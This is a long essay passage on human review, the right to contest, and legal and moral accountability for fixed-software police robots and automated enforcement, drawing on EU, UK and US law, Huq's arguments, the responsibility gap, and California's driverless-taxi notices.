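A reviewer can check a driver's speed more easily than whether the driver was holding a phone. In late 2023 a Dutch driver, Tim Hansen, was fined €380 after a police camera photographed him apparently using a phone at the wheel. He said he had only been scratching his head and that the photograph showed an empty hand. Dutch police have a person check such photographs before a fine goes out, but that person works from the same ambiguous picture as the software, and no second picture can settle the matter as it could in Baltimore. Whether or not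 Hansen was right about the photograph, he knew what had been in his hand, while the reviewer could only judge from the picture. He appealed and faced a wait of up to 26 weeks.

The success rate on appeal doesn't show how often penalties are wrong, because few people appeal. In London, an independent tribunal hears appeals over parking and traffic penalties, many of them from cameras. Motorists win close to half of these appeals in a typical year, partly because councils often decide not to defend them, but fewer than one penalty in a hundred reaches the tribunal. People who know they broke the rules usually pay, and so do many who didn't but can't spare the time to appeal, especially when paying quickly halves the penalty.

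Suppose a city issues 100,000 fines, 2,000 of them by mistake. A thousand drivers appeal and 500 win, all of them rightly. The city might then report an error rate of 0.5 per cent when the true rate is 2 per cent, and 1,500 people would have paid for something they did not do. To estimate the true rate, the city would have to check a random sample of all its fines.

### What makes a review real

A reviewer must be able to change the result, and disagreeing with the machine should be no harder for her than agreeing. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits, cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each draft and sign it if she agreed. If she disagreed, she would have to revise it, and the agency would investigate the discrepancy. She would have full formal authority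 to change the ruling, but a referee with a heavy caseload would have a strong incentive to sign.

She also needs evidence that the machine did not have. On the shopping street, that would include the phone itself, the bystander's account and the robot's recording from before its order until after the man's fall. The man needs a copy of the recording too. Huang and Grote (2026) define contestability in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* as giving a person enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. They point out that this person then has to find the error, whereas the developers and the authority have to show that the model is reliable in general.

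Huang and Grote doubt that the usual kind of explanation gives people enough information to challenge a decision. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different result, such as "a loan would have been approved if income were $5,000 higher". This helps someone plan her next application, but it is a poor way to find errors in the data or the computation. The man with the phone might learn that the robot would have let him pass if the phone had been white, but he still could not prove that the robot was wrong about the black one.

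As a remedy, they propose letting people test the model on a limited number of their own counterfactuals. The man could check how the robot classifies a glove or a spectacle case in the same light, and if it classifies both as guns, he has strong evidence of a fault. This test suits a fixed model well because the version that made the mistake is still available. If the model learned on duty, the police would need to have saved a copy from that evening.

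Like an overseer, the reviewer should ideally look at the picture before seeing the machine's score, so that her judgment is independent of it. It would also help if she did not work for the unit that bought the robots.

How quickly a person must review the decision depends on how much harm a delay would cause. A driver disputing a fine can wait months if he doesn't have to pay in the meantime, but a man held in a cell can't. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's public-sector technology office with the law firm Shoosmiths, calls for review that is "timely, meaningful, and competent". A reviewer who just signs off on the machine's decision within five minutes would meet only the first of those conditions.

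### The rules in the European Union

The best-known right to human intervention is in Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists three exceptions: the person has expressly consented, the processing is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it. Under the first two, the person can still obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Under the third, the authorising law must contain suitable safeguards.

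An explanation alone does not satisfy the right to contest, according to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026). The paper adds that if an organisation can't give people what they need to challenge a decision, automating that decision at all may be questionable.

Article 22 of the GDPR usually does not govern policing. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) notes that the regulation excludes criminal and security investigations. It would normally cover a shopping centre's private security robot, but not a police robot enforcing criminal law.

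The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves another gap. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), an overview of the law, notes that much automated decision-making supplements human judgement and so appears to fall outside the prohibition. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in 2023, when it held that a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 22 may therefore still apply when an official approves whatever the computer produces.

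For the police, the relevant rule is Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, *Automated individual decision-making* (2020). It requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision with appropriate safeguards. These must include at least "the right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller", which here is the police force. Such decisions may not rely on sensitive data, such as race, health or religion, unless suitable measures protect the person. The directive also forbids profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of such data. The article does not mention a right to an explanation or to challenge the decision, but the directive's preamble mentions both.

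If a robot seizes a man because its software has classified his phone as a gun, it has surely made a decision that significantly affects him. Article 11 would therefore forbid the decision unless a legislature had authorised it and given him access to a human. But the article sets no deadline for that access, so a legislature could try to authorise a sealed robot and offer a review the next morning. A court would then have to decide whether that review was an appropriate safeguard, which would be hard to argue if the robot had already broken the man's wrist.

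The Court of Justice has said more about human checks in a case on air travel, CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), usually known as *Ligue des droits humains*. Under EU rules, airlines send passenger records to national units, whose software compares them with databases and with criteria for spotting terrorists and serious criminals. A person must then individually review every positive match "by non-automated means", as European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains. This check happens before other authorities act on the match, so in this report's terms it is closer to approval than to review.

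The Court held that states must give these reviewers clear, precise and objective criteria for verifying a match. According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, the Court also seems to require that passengers learn enough to decide "with full knowledge of the relevant facts" whether to go to court. The Court ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human intervention, and it warned that opaque software could deprive people of an effective remedy. A fixed model would satisfy the rule against self-learning but could still be too opaque for anyone to explain why it matched a particular passenger.

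In the figures before the Court, human reviewers had rejected at least five of every six automated matches, so they were evidently not just approving whatever the system flagged. But as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the Court never said how many false matches would make such a system disproportionate. The ruling binds only passenger-data systems, though a court considering police robots could well adopt its reasoning.

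Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. A person can ask whoever used a listed high-risk system for a clear and meaningful account of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not cover critical infrastructure, and EU or national law can restrict it further. It may not cover the shopping-street robot, for the same reason that the oversight duty in Article 14 may not. Where the right does apply, people still need another rule to have the decision reversed.

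### Britain and the United States

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rules on significant automated decisions. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions.

The Data Protection Act 2018 has a separate version of this right for police decisions. Its amended sections, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), treat a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". That is a better test than whether somebody signed a form, and it would probably cover tickets that an officer approves without looking at them. When a significant decision is solely automated, the police must normally give people information about it and let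 them make representations, challenge it and obtain human intervention.

The police can withhold these safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting national security or avoiding the obstruction of an inquiry. The government's summary, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, explains that they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A human still looks at the decision, but the person it affects may not know or have any say. In *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, the law firm Kennedys advises organisations to watch how regulators and courts interpret "reasonably practicable". For example, if a robot has no radio and its recordings stay on board until it returns to the depot, a force might argue that reconsidering the decision sooner was impracticable, even though the force's own choice of robot caused the delay.

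The United States has no general right to a human decision, though several constitutional rules come close to one in particular settings. Due process requires notice and some kind of hearing before the state takes away certain important things. Columbia University's *Contestability and Law* describes the leading case, *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which New York City stopped John Kelly's welfare payments without a full hearing and the Supreme Court upheld his complaint. Huq adds the right to a jury in criminal trials, which would be hard to reconcile with a machine deciding guilt. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing, but not as the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community.

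When police arrest someone without a warrant and keep them in custody, a judge must also normally decide within 48 hours whether there was good reason for the arrest. This would presumably protect a man whom a robot held for the police. It wouldn't help him if officers arrived after six minutes, saw the phone and let him go, because he would no longer be in custody.

### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

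Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks the law should not create a general right to a human decision. He prefers a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, made by a system that uses sound data, performs well and respects due process, privacy and equality. Some premises of his argument are much stronger than others.

He begins with accuracy and treats it as a property of the whole system. Criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, so the law already tolerates some wrongful convictions. In his view, if a machine makes fewer mistakes than people would, someone it misjudges has a complaint only if the system is flawed. This seems to confuse accepting that a system will make some mistakes with refusing to correct a particular one. A city may accept in advance that some fines will be mistaken, but that gives it no reason to keep a driver's money once she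 has shown that her fine was a mistake.

Next, he argues that human review tends to add mistakes. He cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk score made predictions less accurate. After the Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* traces the finding about predictions to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954 and considers it still sound. But predicting whether someone will reoffend is different from establishing what they were holding yesterday. A probation officer often has little more than the file the score came from, whereas a driver who appeals may bring a receipt or a witness.

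Huq also doubts that the people who appeal will be the ones the machine misclassified. His example is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error stood until a conscientious employee looked into it. He suggests that for every Catherine there may be an "Elizabeth Taylor" who appeals even though the machine classified her correctly, and the reviewer can't easily tell them apart. Wealth and education may be better predictors of who appeals than whether the machine made a mistake.

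Suppose 1,000 fines include 20 mistaken ones, and 15 of the wrongly fined drivers appeal, along with 45 of the rightly fined. A reviewer who cancels 80 per cent of the mistaken fines and 20 per cent of the correct ones would fix 12 errors and make nine new ones, so the total would fall from 20 to 17. If 100 rightly fined drivers appealed instead of 45, she would make 20 new errors and the total would rise to 28. Huq could therefore be right that review increases the number of errors. But wrongly upholding a fine punishes an innocent person, which is worse than costing the city a little money by wrongly cancelling one. His worry is more serious for bail, where a mistaken release can end in a violent crime.

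Huq also assumes that a human has nothing to add when a rule is fixed. If the only legal question is whether a car exceeded 50 miles per hour, he reasons, new facts or excuses are irrelevant. This is correct about excuses, at least where the law allows none, but Huq overlooks drivers who dispute the measurement, as the driver at the red light in Baltimore could.

Huq's best point is that correcting cases one at a time can leave a bad system running. Money spent on hearings could pay for audits that fix the error for everybody, and Baltimore's audit revealed far more than any single appeal could have. Yet someone has to notice that an audit is needed, and people who know they are innocent will report errors without being paid. Huq acknowledges that individual reviews may help with diagnosis. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for combining an individual right to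 contest with regulation of the whole system, which seems better than relying on either alone.

The remaining dispute is about dignity and voice. Huq thinks a rushed hearing before a powerful stranger can be more humiliating than an impersonal machine, and notes that some people find it easier to talk to a therapy chatbot because they don't feel judged. He also finds that American law rarely protects participation for its own sake. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reply that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which arguments based on human error leave out. Huq may be right about humiliation for many people, but nobody would have to use a right to ask for a human, and those who want someone to hear them would lose something without it.

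The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade in time, and it may well do so for parking fines. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) offers a more durable reason for review. It argues that a rule drawn from data may fit most people and still not fit the person being judged. The more harm a mistake would do, the surer the decision-maker should be that the rule fits.

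Even if Huq is right, his argument would not cover the robot on the shopping street. He limits it to decisions that are made in large numbers and have enough past data to predict from, and he considers machines unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element. Deciding whether to use force on someone requires judging what is necessary and proportionate, so it falls outside the decisions he would give to machines. The case for a right to review is therefore strongest when a person has new evidence or faces serious harm, and both are true of the man with the phone.

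### After the wrongful stop

An officer who reviews the stop the next day can withdraw any charge against the detained man, correct the record that describes him as armed, have his name removed from any list it was added to, and tell his employer why he missed work. If officers released him within minutes, there may be no decision left to reverse, so the police should let him ask for a finding that the stop was wrong. Without that finding, the next officer who looks him up may read only that a robot detained him over a suspected handgun.

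She cannot heal his wrist, and damages are a separate matter. She also cannot make the people who saw him face down on the pavement forget it, though a public correction might help.

The reviewer has also left the robot unchanged. A human officer who made this mistake would at least remember the man's face, but the robot will probably give him the same order if he takes out the same phone in the same light the following evening. It could stop him again even after he had won ten appeals.

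The delay matters even more for other people. Suppose a fault makes a fleet of robots wrongly stop five people every day, one in 50 of them appeals, and an appeal takes 30 days. The first appeal would arrive on about the tenth day, after 50 wrongful stops, and succeed on the fortieth, after 200. If it only clears the man who brought it, 199 people still have an uncorrected record and the robots wrongly stop five more people the next day. If the police had suspended the robots' power to restrain people as soon as they received a credible appeal, they would have prevented 150 of the 200 stops.

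When an appeal succeeds, the reviewer should check whether the robot would make the same mistake again, and she needs the authority to act on what she finds. She could have testers stage the scene 200 times with harmless phones, using the same version of the software. If the police have published a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, she should expect about two false alarms. If the test produces about that many, the man may simply have been unlucky. If it produces 30, she should be able to order the force to install a corrected version or withdraw the robots. The force should also search its records for similar stops and contact the people involved, since most of them will never have appealed.

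## Accountability for what a fixed machine does

A successful appeal can clear the man with the phone, but somebody still has to answer for his broken wrist. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain an act, face judgement for it and bear the consequences. It is clear whom to ask first when an officer breaks a wrist, but when a robot does it, twenty people may have had some part in the injury, and perhaps none of them was present.

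### Explanation, blame, liability and repair

People who want someone "held accountable" may want any of four things. They may want to know why the robot acted as it did, or whether anybody deserves moral blame. They may want a court to hold a person or an organisation liable. They may also want the injured man to get the redress he needs, which could include an apology and money for his treatment and lost wages.

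Blame, compensation and explanation do not always come together. A driver whose brakes fail without warning may deserve no blame, yet her insurer pays for the damage. A city may pay a victim $80,000 to settle a lawsuit without admitting or explaining anything. In Baltimore County, the inspector general explained in detail how a cancelled alert led to an armed police response, but the students' lawsuit is still undecided. An engineer who ignored a warning may deserve a great deal of blame even if the deadline for suing her has passed.

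Repair is the easiest of the four for a city to provide, because it only takes money. But even a city that pays every victim promptly will have to keep paying if it never finds out why its robots injure people.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that there could be nobody to blame for what some machines do. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007).

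1. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if she could foresee it and had enough control over its cause.
2. The people who build and deploy an autonomous machine cannot foresee or control its particular acts.
3. The machine cannot be morally responsible either.
4. Therefore, when the machine wrongly harms someone, there may be nobody who is morally responsible.
5. It is wrong to use lethal force unless somebody can be responsible for it.
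6. Therefore it is wrong to let such a machine use lethal force.

Sparrow, writing about war, supplies the last two steps by considering each possible culprit. If the programmers warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong target, they seem to have passed on the risk. The more the weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the commander who sent it. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act with some independence but whom we do not hold fully responsible.

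### Whether a fixed machine leaves a gap

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which fits a fixed robot poorly. Matthias was writing about machines that change their own rules while in operation, whose makers can honestly claim that the machines behaved differently when they left the factory. The maker of a fixed robot has no such excuse, because the version that grabbed the man is the version it sold. Engineers can keep a copy and test it again. The police force should also have a signed and dated document approving that version for the street.

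The premise is partly right, because engineers cannot read a neural network line by line as they would an ordinary program. Someone who has studied a fixed model for a year may still fail to predict how it will classify a particular phone.

But people can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing each instance of it. A builder who throws bricks off a roof into a busy street can't tell whom he will hit, but nobody would excuse him for that. In the earlier invented example, an official who reads the test results knows that the robot will raise about 999 false alarms for every 100,000 dark objects. She doesn't know that one of them will involve this man at dusk, but she accepted the risk on behalf of everyone who carries a phone, so people can fairly ask her to justify it. She might have a good answer, such as evidence that officers on the same streets had been injuring twice as many innocent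 people.

Testers can't stage every situation. Suppose a shop opens a week after the approval, and its neon sign casts a stripe of light across the phone that makes it look like the barrel of a gun. The official could not have foreseen the sign, but she knew that the street would contain things the tests did not. She could have limited the damage by making the robot wait longer or forbidding it to touch anyone. If she took every reasonable precaution and the robot still made the mistake because of the sign, perhaps nobody deserves blame.

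That may be an acceptable result for an accident. Sparrow's supporters could reply that a police robot's use of force isn't an accident like a fall from a ladder, because the state sent the machine out to use force on people. This reply is fair, and it means that somebody must answer for giving the robot an arm, even if nobody could have prevented this mistake.

Blame can also be hard to divide among many contributors. A contractor labelled the training pictures in a hurry, an engineer threw out the ones taken at dusk because they were blurry, and a tester staged 500 scenes instead of 1,000 to save a week. Then a lieutenant sent the robot to a street full of people with phones. Each of them can truthfully say that his own part would not have broken anyone's wrist by itself. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Freezing the software does not solve it, because the frozen model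 contains the result of all these choices but no record of who made them. A police force can reduce the problem by making one person responsible for asking about each choice before she approves the robot. She is then at fault if she never asked about the dusk pictures, but an engineer is at fault if he lied when she asked.

Retesting the same version is also much less useful if the robot saved no pictures. Investigators could stage similar scenes and confirm that the robot sometimes mistakes phones for guns, but they already knew that from the published error rate. They could not establish how the robot interpreted its images of this man at that moment.

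For a fixed machine, the gap in accountability tends to narrow over time. The police chief may not know about the fault on the first evening. By the third complaint about a phone at dusk, she knows about it, and any further injury is partly the result of her decision to keep the robots on patrol. If the robots learned on duty, she could at least hope that they had corrected themselves.

### Why the robot can't answer for itself

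The argument's third premise looks safer. Miller (2025) defends a version of it in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, where he considers whether a robot can hold an institutional role at all. In his view, an institution such as the police exists to provide a collective good, here the security of the community, and an officer's role consists partly of rights and duties that come from that good. For example, an officer has a right to arrest offenders, limited by moral principles such as the one against taking innocent life. Whoever holds the role must be able to recognise moral considerations and act on them. Robots can't, so Miller concludes that they can perform tasks inside a police force but can't be police officers.

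He also distinguishes authority from control. A constable can understand that her sergeant has a right to give her an order and that she has a duty to obey it. An operator who steers a robot just causes it to move. Nobody can discipline the robot for disobedience, because it has no duty to obey.

To get round this, designers could program the robot to respond to physical signs that usually accompany moral facts, such as raised hands as a sign of surrender. Miller thinks this approach faces very serious and perhaps insurmountable obstacles. People also raise their hands to hail a taxi or reach for a shelf. He sensibly limits his claims to current and near-future robots, which makes his argument particularly suitable for a fixed robot, because its abilities will not grow while it is in service.

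A legislature could make a robot a legal person that people can sue, as they can sue a company, even though neither has feelings. But a robot has no money, so somebody would have to set some aside for claims against it, which would amount to insurance. Legal personhood could also help the people who built and deployed the robot avoid liability.

The word "officer" can therefore mislead people about who is accountable. If a police chief announces that she has suspended Officer K after an injury, it sounds as though someone has been disciplined, when she has only taken a machine out of service.

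Miller would restrict robots to specialised tasks that need no moral judgement and that humans tightly control. Checking number plates might qualify, but deciding whether to pull a man to the ground would not, even if the robot's designers had written every rule in advance.

### The nearest human

When a machine can't take the blame, people may blame the person closest to it. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, an operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it.

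In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but its software repeatedly changed how it classified her. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The only person a court punished was Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators faulted both her and the company's weak safety procedures. Vasquez had been looking at her phone and could have braked if she had watched the road, so she was not a pure crumple zone.

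An officer connected with the robot on the shopping street could fare worse. Suppose the robot can restrain people only if an officer turns its key each day. Officer Lee turned the key that morning, and the shift sheet lists her as the robot's supervisor. At dusk she is three streets away, walking between four other robots she supervises. The robot on the shopping street has no radio, and it pulls the man down ten seconds after its order. An internal report could easily conclude that "the supervising officer failed to intervene", which would be true but unfair.

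Before disciplining her, the police force should have to state what she could have done differently, when, and with what information. If her only option was to refuse to turn the key, the force should ask whether she knew of any reason to refuse and whether she would have lost her job for refusing.

Such a test would not excuse everyone. The officer in Reno who arrested Jason Killinger could have prevented the mistake by accepting the driving licence he was holding, so it is right to blame him as well as the casino's system.

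### Who answers for the broken wrist

Those who might be to blame in the phone case are the manufacturer, the official who approved the robot, the police chief, an officer on the scene and the city. Their blame depends mostly on what happened before the man took out his phone. The table gives several invented histories that all end with the same injury.

| What happened beforehand | Who is most to blame |
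|---|---|
| The manufacturer knew that its model mistook dark phones for guns at dusk, and concealed this | The manufacturer |
| The manufacturer disclosed the weakness, and the official approved the robot for evening patrols anyway | The approving official |
| The official approved the robot for daylight only, and the chief sent it out at dusk | The police chief |
| An officer beside the robot saw that the object was a phone, had time to press the stop button and did nothing | The officer, along with whoever left the fault in place |
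| The official asked for tests at dusk, and the council refused to pay for them but ordered the patrol to start | The city's elected council |
| Everybody took reasonable care, and the neon sign defeated every precaution | Perhaps nobody |

In most of these cases the city should probably pay the man first and then recover the money from the manufacturer if it can, because he cannot easily find out which row of the table applies to him.

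Isaacs and colleagues divide the harm differently, with legal liability in mind. If a robot works as designed but the police use it for a harmful purpose, they would hold the police liable. If the police give it a suitable task and it malfunctions, they would usually start with the manufacturer. But they might also hold the police liable if a malfunction was likely to be dangerous in that place. Their example is New York's decision to put a patrol robot weighing nearly 400 pounds in the Times Square subway station, where the platforms are narrow and people can fall onto the tracks. If a robot achieves its goal in an unexpected and harmful way, such as catching a bank robber but injuring bystanders, both the manufacturer and the police could be liable.

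The phone case is hard to classify. The robot's mistake seems to be a malfunction, but if the police bought the robot knowing that it would mistake 1 per cent of harmless objects for guns, it was working as well as the manufacturer had promised. A manufacturer that stated its robot's error rate honestly could therefore use that rate as a defence, but the buyer who accepted it should not be able to.

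### Suing the city for a violation of rights

In the United States, the man would probably consider suing under Section 1983, a federal law that lets people claim damages from any "person" who violates their constitutional rights while acting under state authority. A robot is not a person, so he would have to sue an officer or a city.

Suing an officer would be difficult because nobody ordered this particular act and because officials have qualified immunity, which protects them unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. Isaacs and colleagues describe how narrowly courts can read this requirement. One court held that a case barring police from releasing a dog on a suspect who was lying down did not clearly establish the rights of a man who was sitting with his arms raised. A court might likewise distinguish a robot from a dog, and officers could argue that each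 new sensor or software feature makes the earlier cases irrelevant.

Cities cannot claim qualified immunity, as the Supreme Court held in *Owen v. City of Independence* (1980), but the man would still have to show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. The Court set that requirement in *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a case about New York City forcing pregnant employees to take unpaid leave. It held that a city counts as a person under Section 1983 but is not liable just because it employs someone who breaks the law.

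An officer's mistake is often not city policy, because she may have ignored her training or lost her temper. A fixed robot can't depart from its instructions in that way. Suppose its approved rule is to restrain anyone the model classifies as armed who doesn't lie down within ten seconds. The robot applied that rule to the man, as it would have to anyone else who produced the same image. This looks more like city policy than almost anything a human officer does. In *Pembaur v. City of Cincinnati* (1986), the Court held that even a single decision can be policy if the official who makes it has final authority over the matter, so the signature on the approval could be important evidence.

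The city would reply that its policy was to restrain people with guns, and that grabbing a man with a phone was a mistake in carrying it out. It could compare buying a robot to hiring the deputy in *Board of County Commissioners of Bryan County v. Brown* (1997). A sheriff had hired the deputy without properly checking his record, and the deputy later injured a woman. The county was not liable, because the injury was not a plainly obvious consequence of hiring him.

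The comparison seems weak where the city knew the error rate. The sheriff could not test his deputy on 100,000 suspects before hiring him. A city that has read that 91 per cent of its robot's orders will go to people with harmless objects should expect such orders. The city's argument is stronger if the fault was hidden, and the first victim of a hidden fault may well lose. Later victims would have a better claim if they could show that the city had received complaints and done nothing. No court seems to have ruled on any of this yet.

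The man must also show that the robot violated the constitution. It probably did "seize" him, even though no officer touched him. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), police had blocked a road with a lorry, and a fleeing driver crashed into it and died. The Court treated this as a seizure because the police had intended the roadblock to stop him. The police also put a robot with an arm on the street to stop people. But the constitution forbids only unreasonable seizures, and courts allow for reasonable mistakes. They judge force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, which is hard to do when no officer was there. A court could instead ask whether a reasonable official who knew the test results would have approved the rule.

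If the robot belonged to a state police agency instead of a city, the man could not get damages from the agency under Section 1983, because the Supreme Court has held that states and their agencies are not "persons" under that law. Two people with the same injury from the same model of robot could therefore have very different chances of getting damages, depending on whether a city or a state agency owned it.

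### Suing the manufacturer

Isaacs and colleagues expect qualified immunity to push victims towards suing manufacturers. A victim could argue that the manufacturer had failed to adopt a reasonable safer design, such as a lock that prevents the robot from using force in some conditions. But it is hard to prove what went wrong inside the software. They discuss a proposal to adapt *res ipsa loquitur*, a rule that lets a court infer negligence from the nature of an accident. If a robot hurt someone who had done nothing careless, a court could infer from the robot's data that its code was at fault. The manufacturer would then have to produce evidence to the contrary.

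Many scholars writing on driverless cars would make the manufacturer bear more of the liability as the car becomes more autonomous. For police robots, however, Isaacs and colleagues suggest that greater autonomy should perhaps mean more liability for the police force. They wrote in 2023 that no evidence showed robots to be better than people at judging whether someone is suspicious, deceptive or about to attack. If the police could escape liability by automating such judgements, they would have an incentive to automate too much. This argument seems right, and it is strongest for a sealed robot, because the force has chosen to give up the supervision that might have prevented the injury.

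The European Union has gone further in making manufacturers liable. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to turn it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. A robot sold in 2025 would generally stay under the old rules.

The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The victim must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that a defect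 is likely.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. This defence is nearly useless for a fixed model, because a model that mistakes phones for guns in May was already doing so when it went on the market. Where national law allows, the manufacturer could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be hard to argue if the model mistook a phone for a gun at dusk, because any tester could have tried that case.

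The directive also bars a manufacturer from arguing that a defect arose later if the cause was a lack of software updates that were needed for safety and within its control. Suppose a new phone looks more like a gun than any phone in the tests. A manufacturer that never supplied an update could be liable. But if it delivered the update to the depot and the police left the robot on the street for another six months without installing it, the manufacturer could argue that installation was beyond its control. A police force that seals its robots may therefore take over some of the manufacturer's risk, and its contract should settle who has to install updates and how quickly.

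The directive doesn't cover the police force as a user, so the man would need national law to claim against it. He could have no claim against either the manufacturer or the police if the manufacturer had supplied the update and national law protected the police. The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. A woman who spent ten minutes face down on the pavement and got up unhurt would have no claim under it.

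### The taxi with nobody to ticket

Police in San Bruno, California, faced a milder form of the accountability problem in September 2025. During an operation against drunk driving, officers saw a driverless Waymo taxi make an illegal U-turn. They stopped the car but wrote no ticket because, the department said, their citation books "don't have a box for 'robot'". Newsday (2025) reports that police could leave a parking ticket with an empty car, but could ticket only a human driver or operator for a moving violation. The state recorded moving violations against an individual's driving licence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026).

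Everybody knew which company ran the taxi, and the officers phoned the company to report the "glitch", so the case raised no philosophical puzzle about control. The problem was that California had no procedure in force for a car without a driver.

In 2024 the legislature had passed a law to provide one, but it had not yet taken effect. CalMatters' *AB 1777* (2024) traces the law back to a plan to have police cite the manufacturer. The final version lets police issue only a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which gives the alleged violation, the time and place, and the number plate. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours. Land Line, a magazine for truckers, reported that critics complained the law named no penalty for receiving a notice or for failing to pass it on.

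The DMV's regulations already provided for some consequences before the procedure began on 1 July 2026. The department reviews each incident and decides what the manufacturer must correct. If the manufacturer can't correct the problem or the violations continue, the DMV can restrict or suspend its permit. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that the department can also limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its cars may drive.

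In November 2026, the DMV used its power over permits to bar Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that three taxis entered a closed construction zone on Route 101, and that another reportedly failed to comply with a police vehicle that was slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The ban will last until the company shows that its cars handle construction zones and emergency vehicles safely. It is unclear whether any of the new notices contributed to the decision.

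A ban like this probably influences a company much more than a ticket would. Waymo has more than 1,000 taxis in Los Angeles alone and could easily pay traffic fines, but it can't ignore losing access to every freeway in the state. The DMV also did not have to decide who was morally to blame or wait for a victim to sue.

The notices may help victims too. Garcia (2026), in *Calif. AV Notices Reshape Crash Data Preservation, Discovery*, expects them to affect how manufacturers respond to crashes and what happens in civil lawsuits. For instance, an injured cyclist's lawyer would know from a notice with an exact time and place which of the car's records to request before anyone deletes them.

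A similar system for police robots would need some changes. In California, the police report a company's cars to a separate department. If the police wrote the notices about their own robots, they might write very few. The man with the phone and the bystander should be able to file a notice themselves, and it should go to a body that is independent of the police and can suspend the robot's permit.

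California's rules also depend on humans being able to reach the vehicle. A company must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds and direct its cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of a message. Covington (2026), a law firm, notes that manufacturers must also tell first responders how to remove a vehicle from the road. A sealed robot with no radio would fail the first two requirements. Dave Cortese, a state senator who wants to limit how many cars one remote operator can monitor, asked "where is the nearest human?" in CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. His answer for a driverless taxi is the remote operator, whereas the nearest human to the robot on the shopping street is a passer-by.

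### Recording who decided what

The Policing Project has proposed rules that would keep a human decision behind most of what a police robot does. Human operators would decide where the robot goes and how it interacts with people, though it could avoid obstacles by itself. The system would automatically record the operators' commands in an audit log. An operator who spoke to someone through the robot would have to give her name and agency first. Police would normally announce in advance where a robot will patrol and why, and an outside official such as an inspector general would regularly check how the police use it.

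These rules would largely prevent a responsibility gap, because each order to a member of the public would come from an operator identified in the log. They would also prohibit the robot on the shopping street, which decides on its own to give orders and use force. The Policing Project asks for a reasonable degree of control by human operators. Supporters of sealed robots will think the prohibition too strict, and could say that humans decided how the robot would interact with people when they approved its rules. But that approval gives an operator no control over what the robot does months later.

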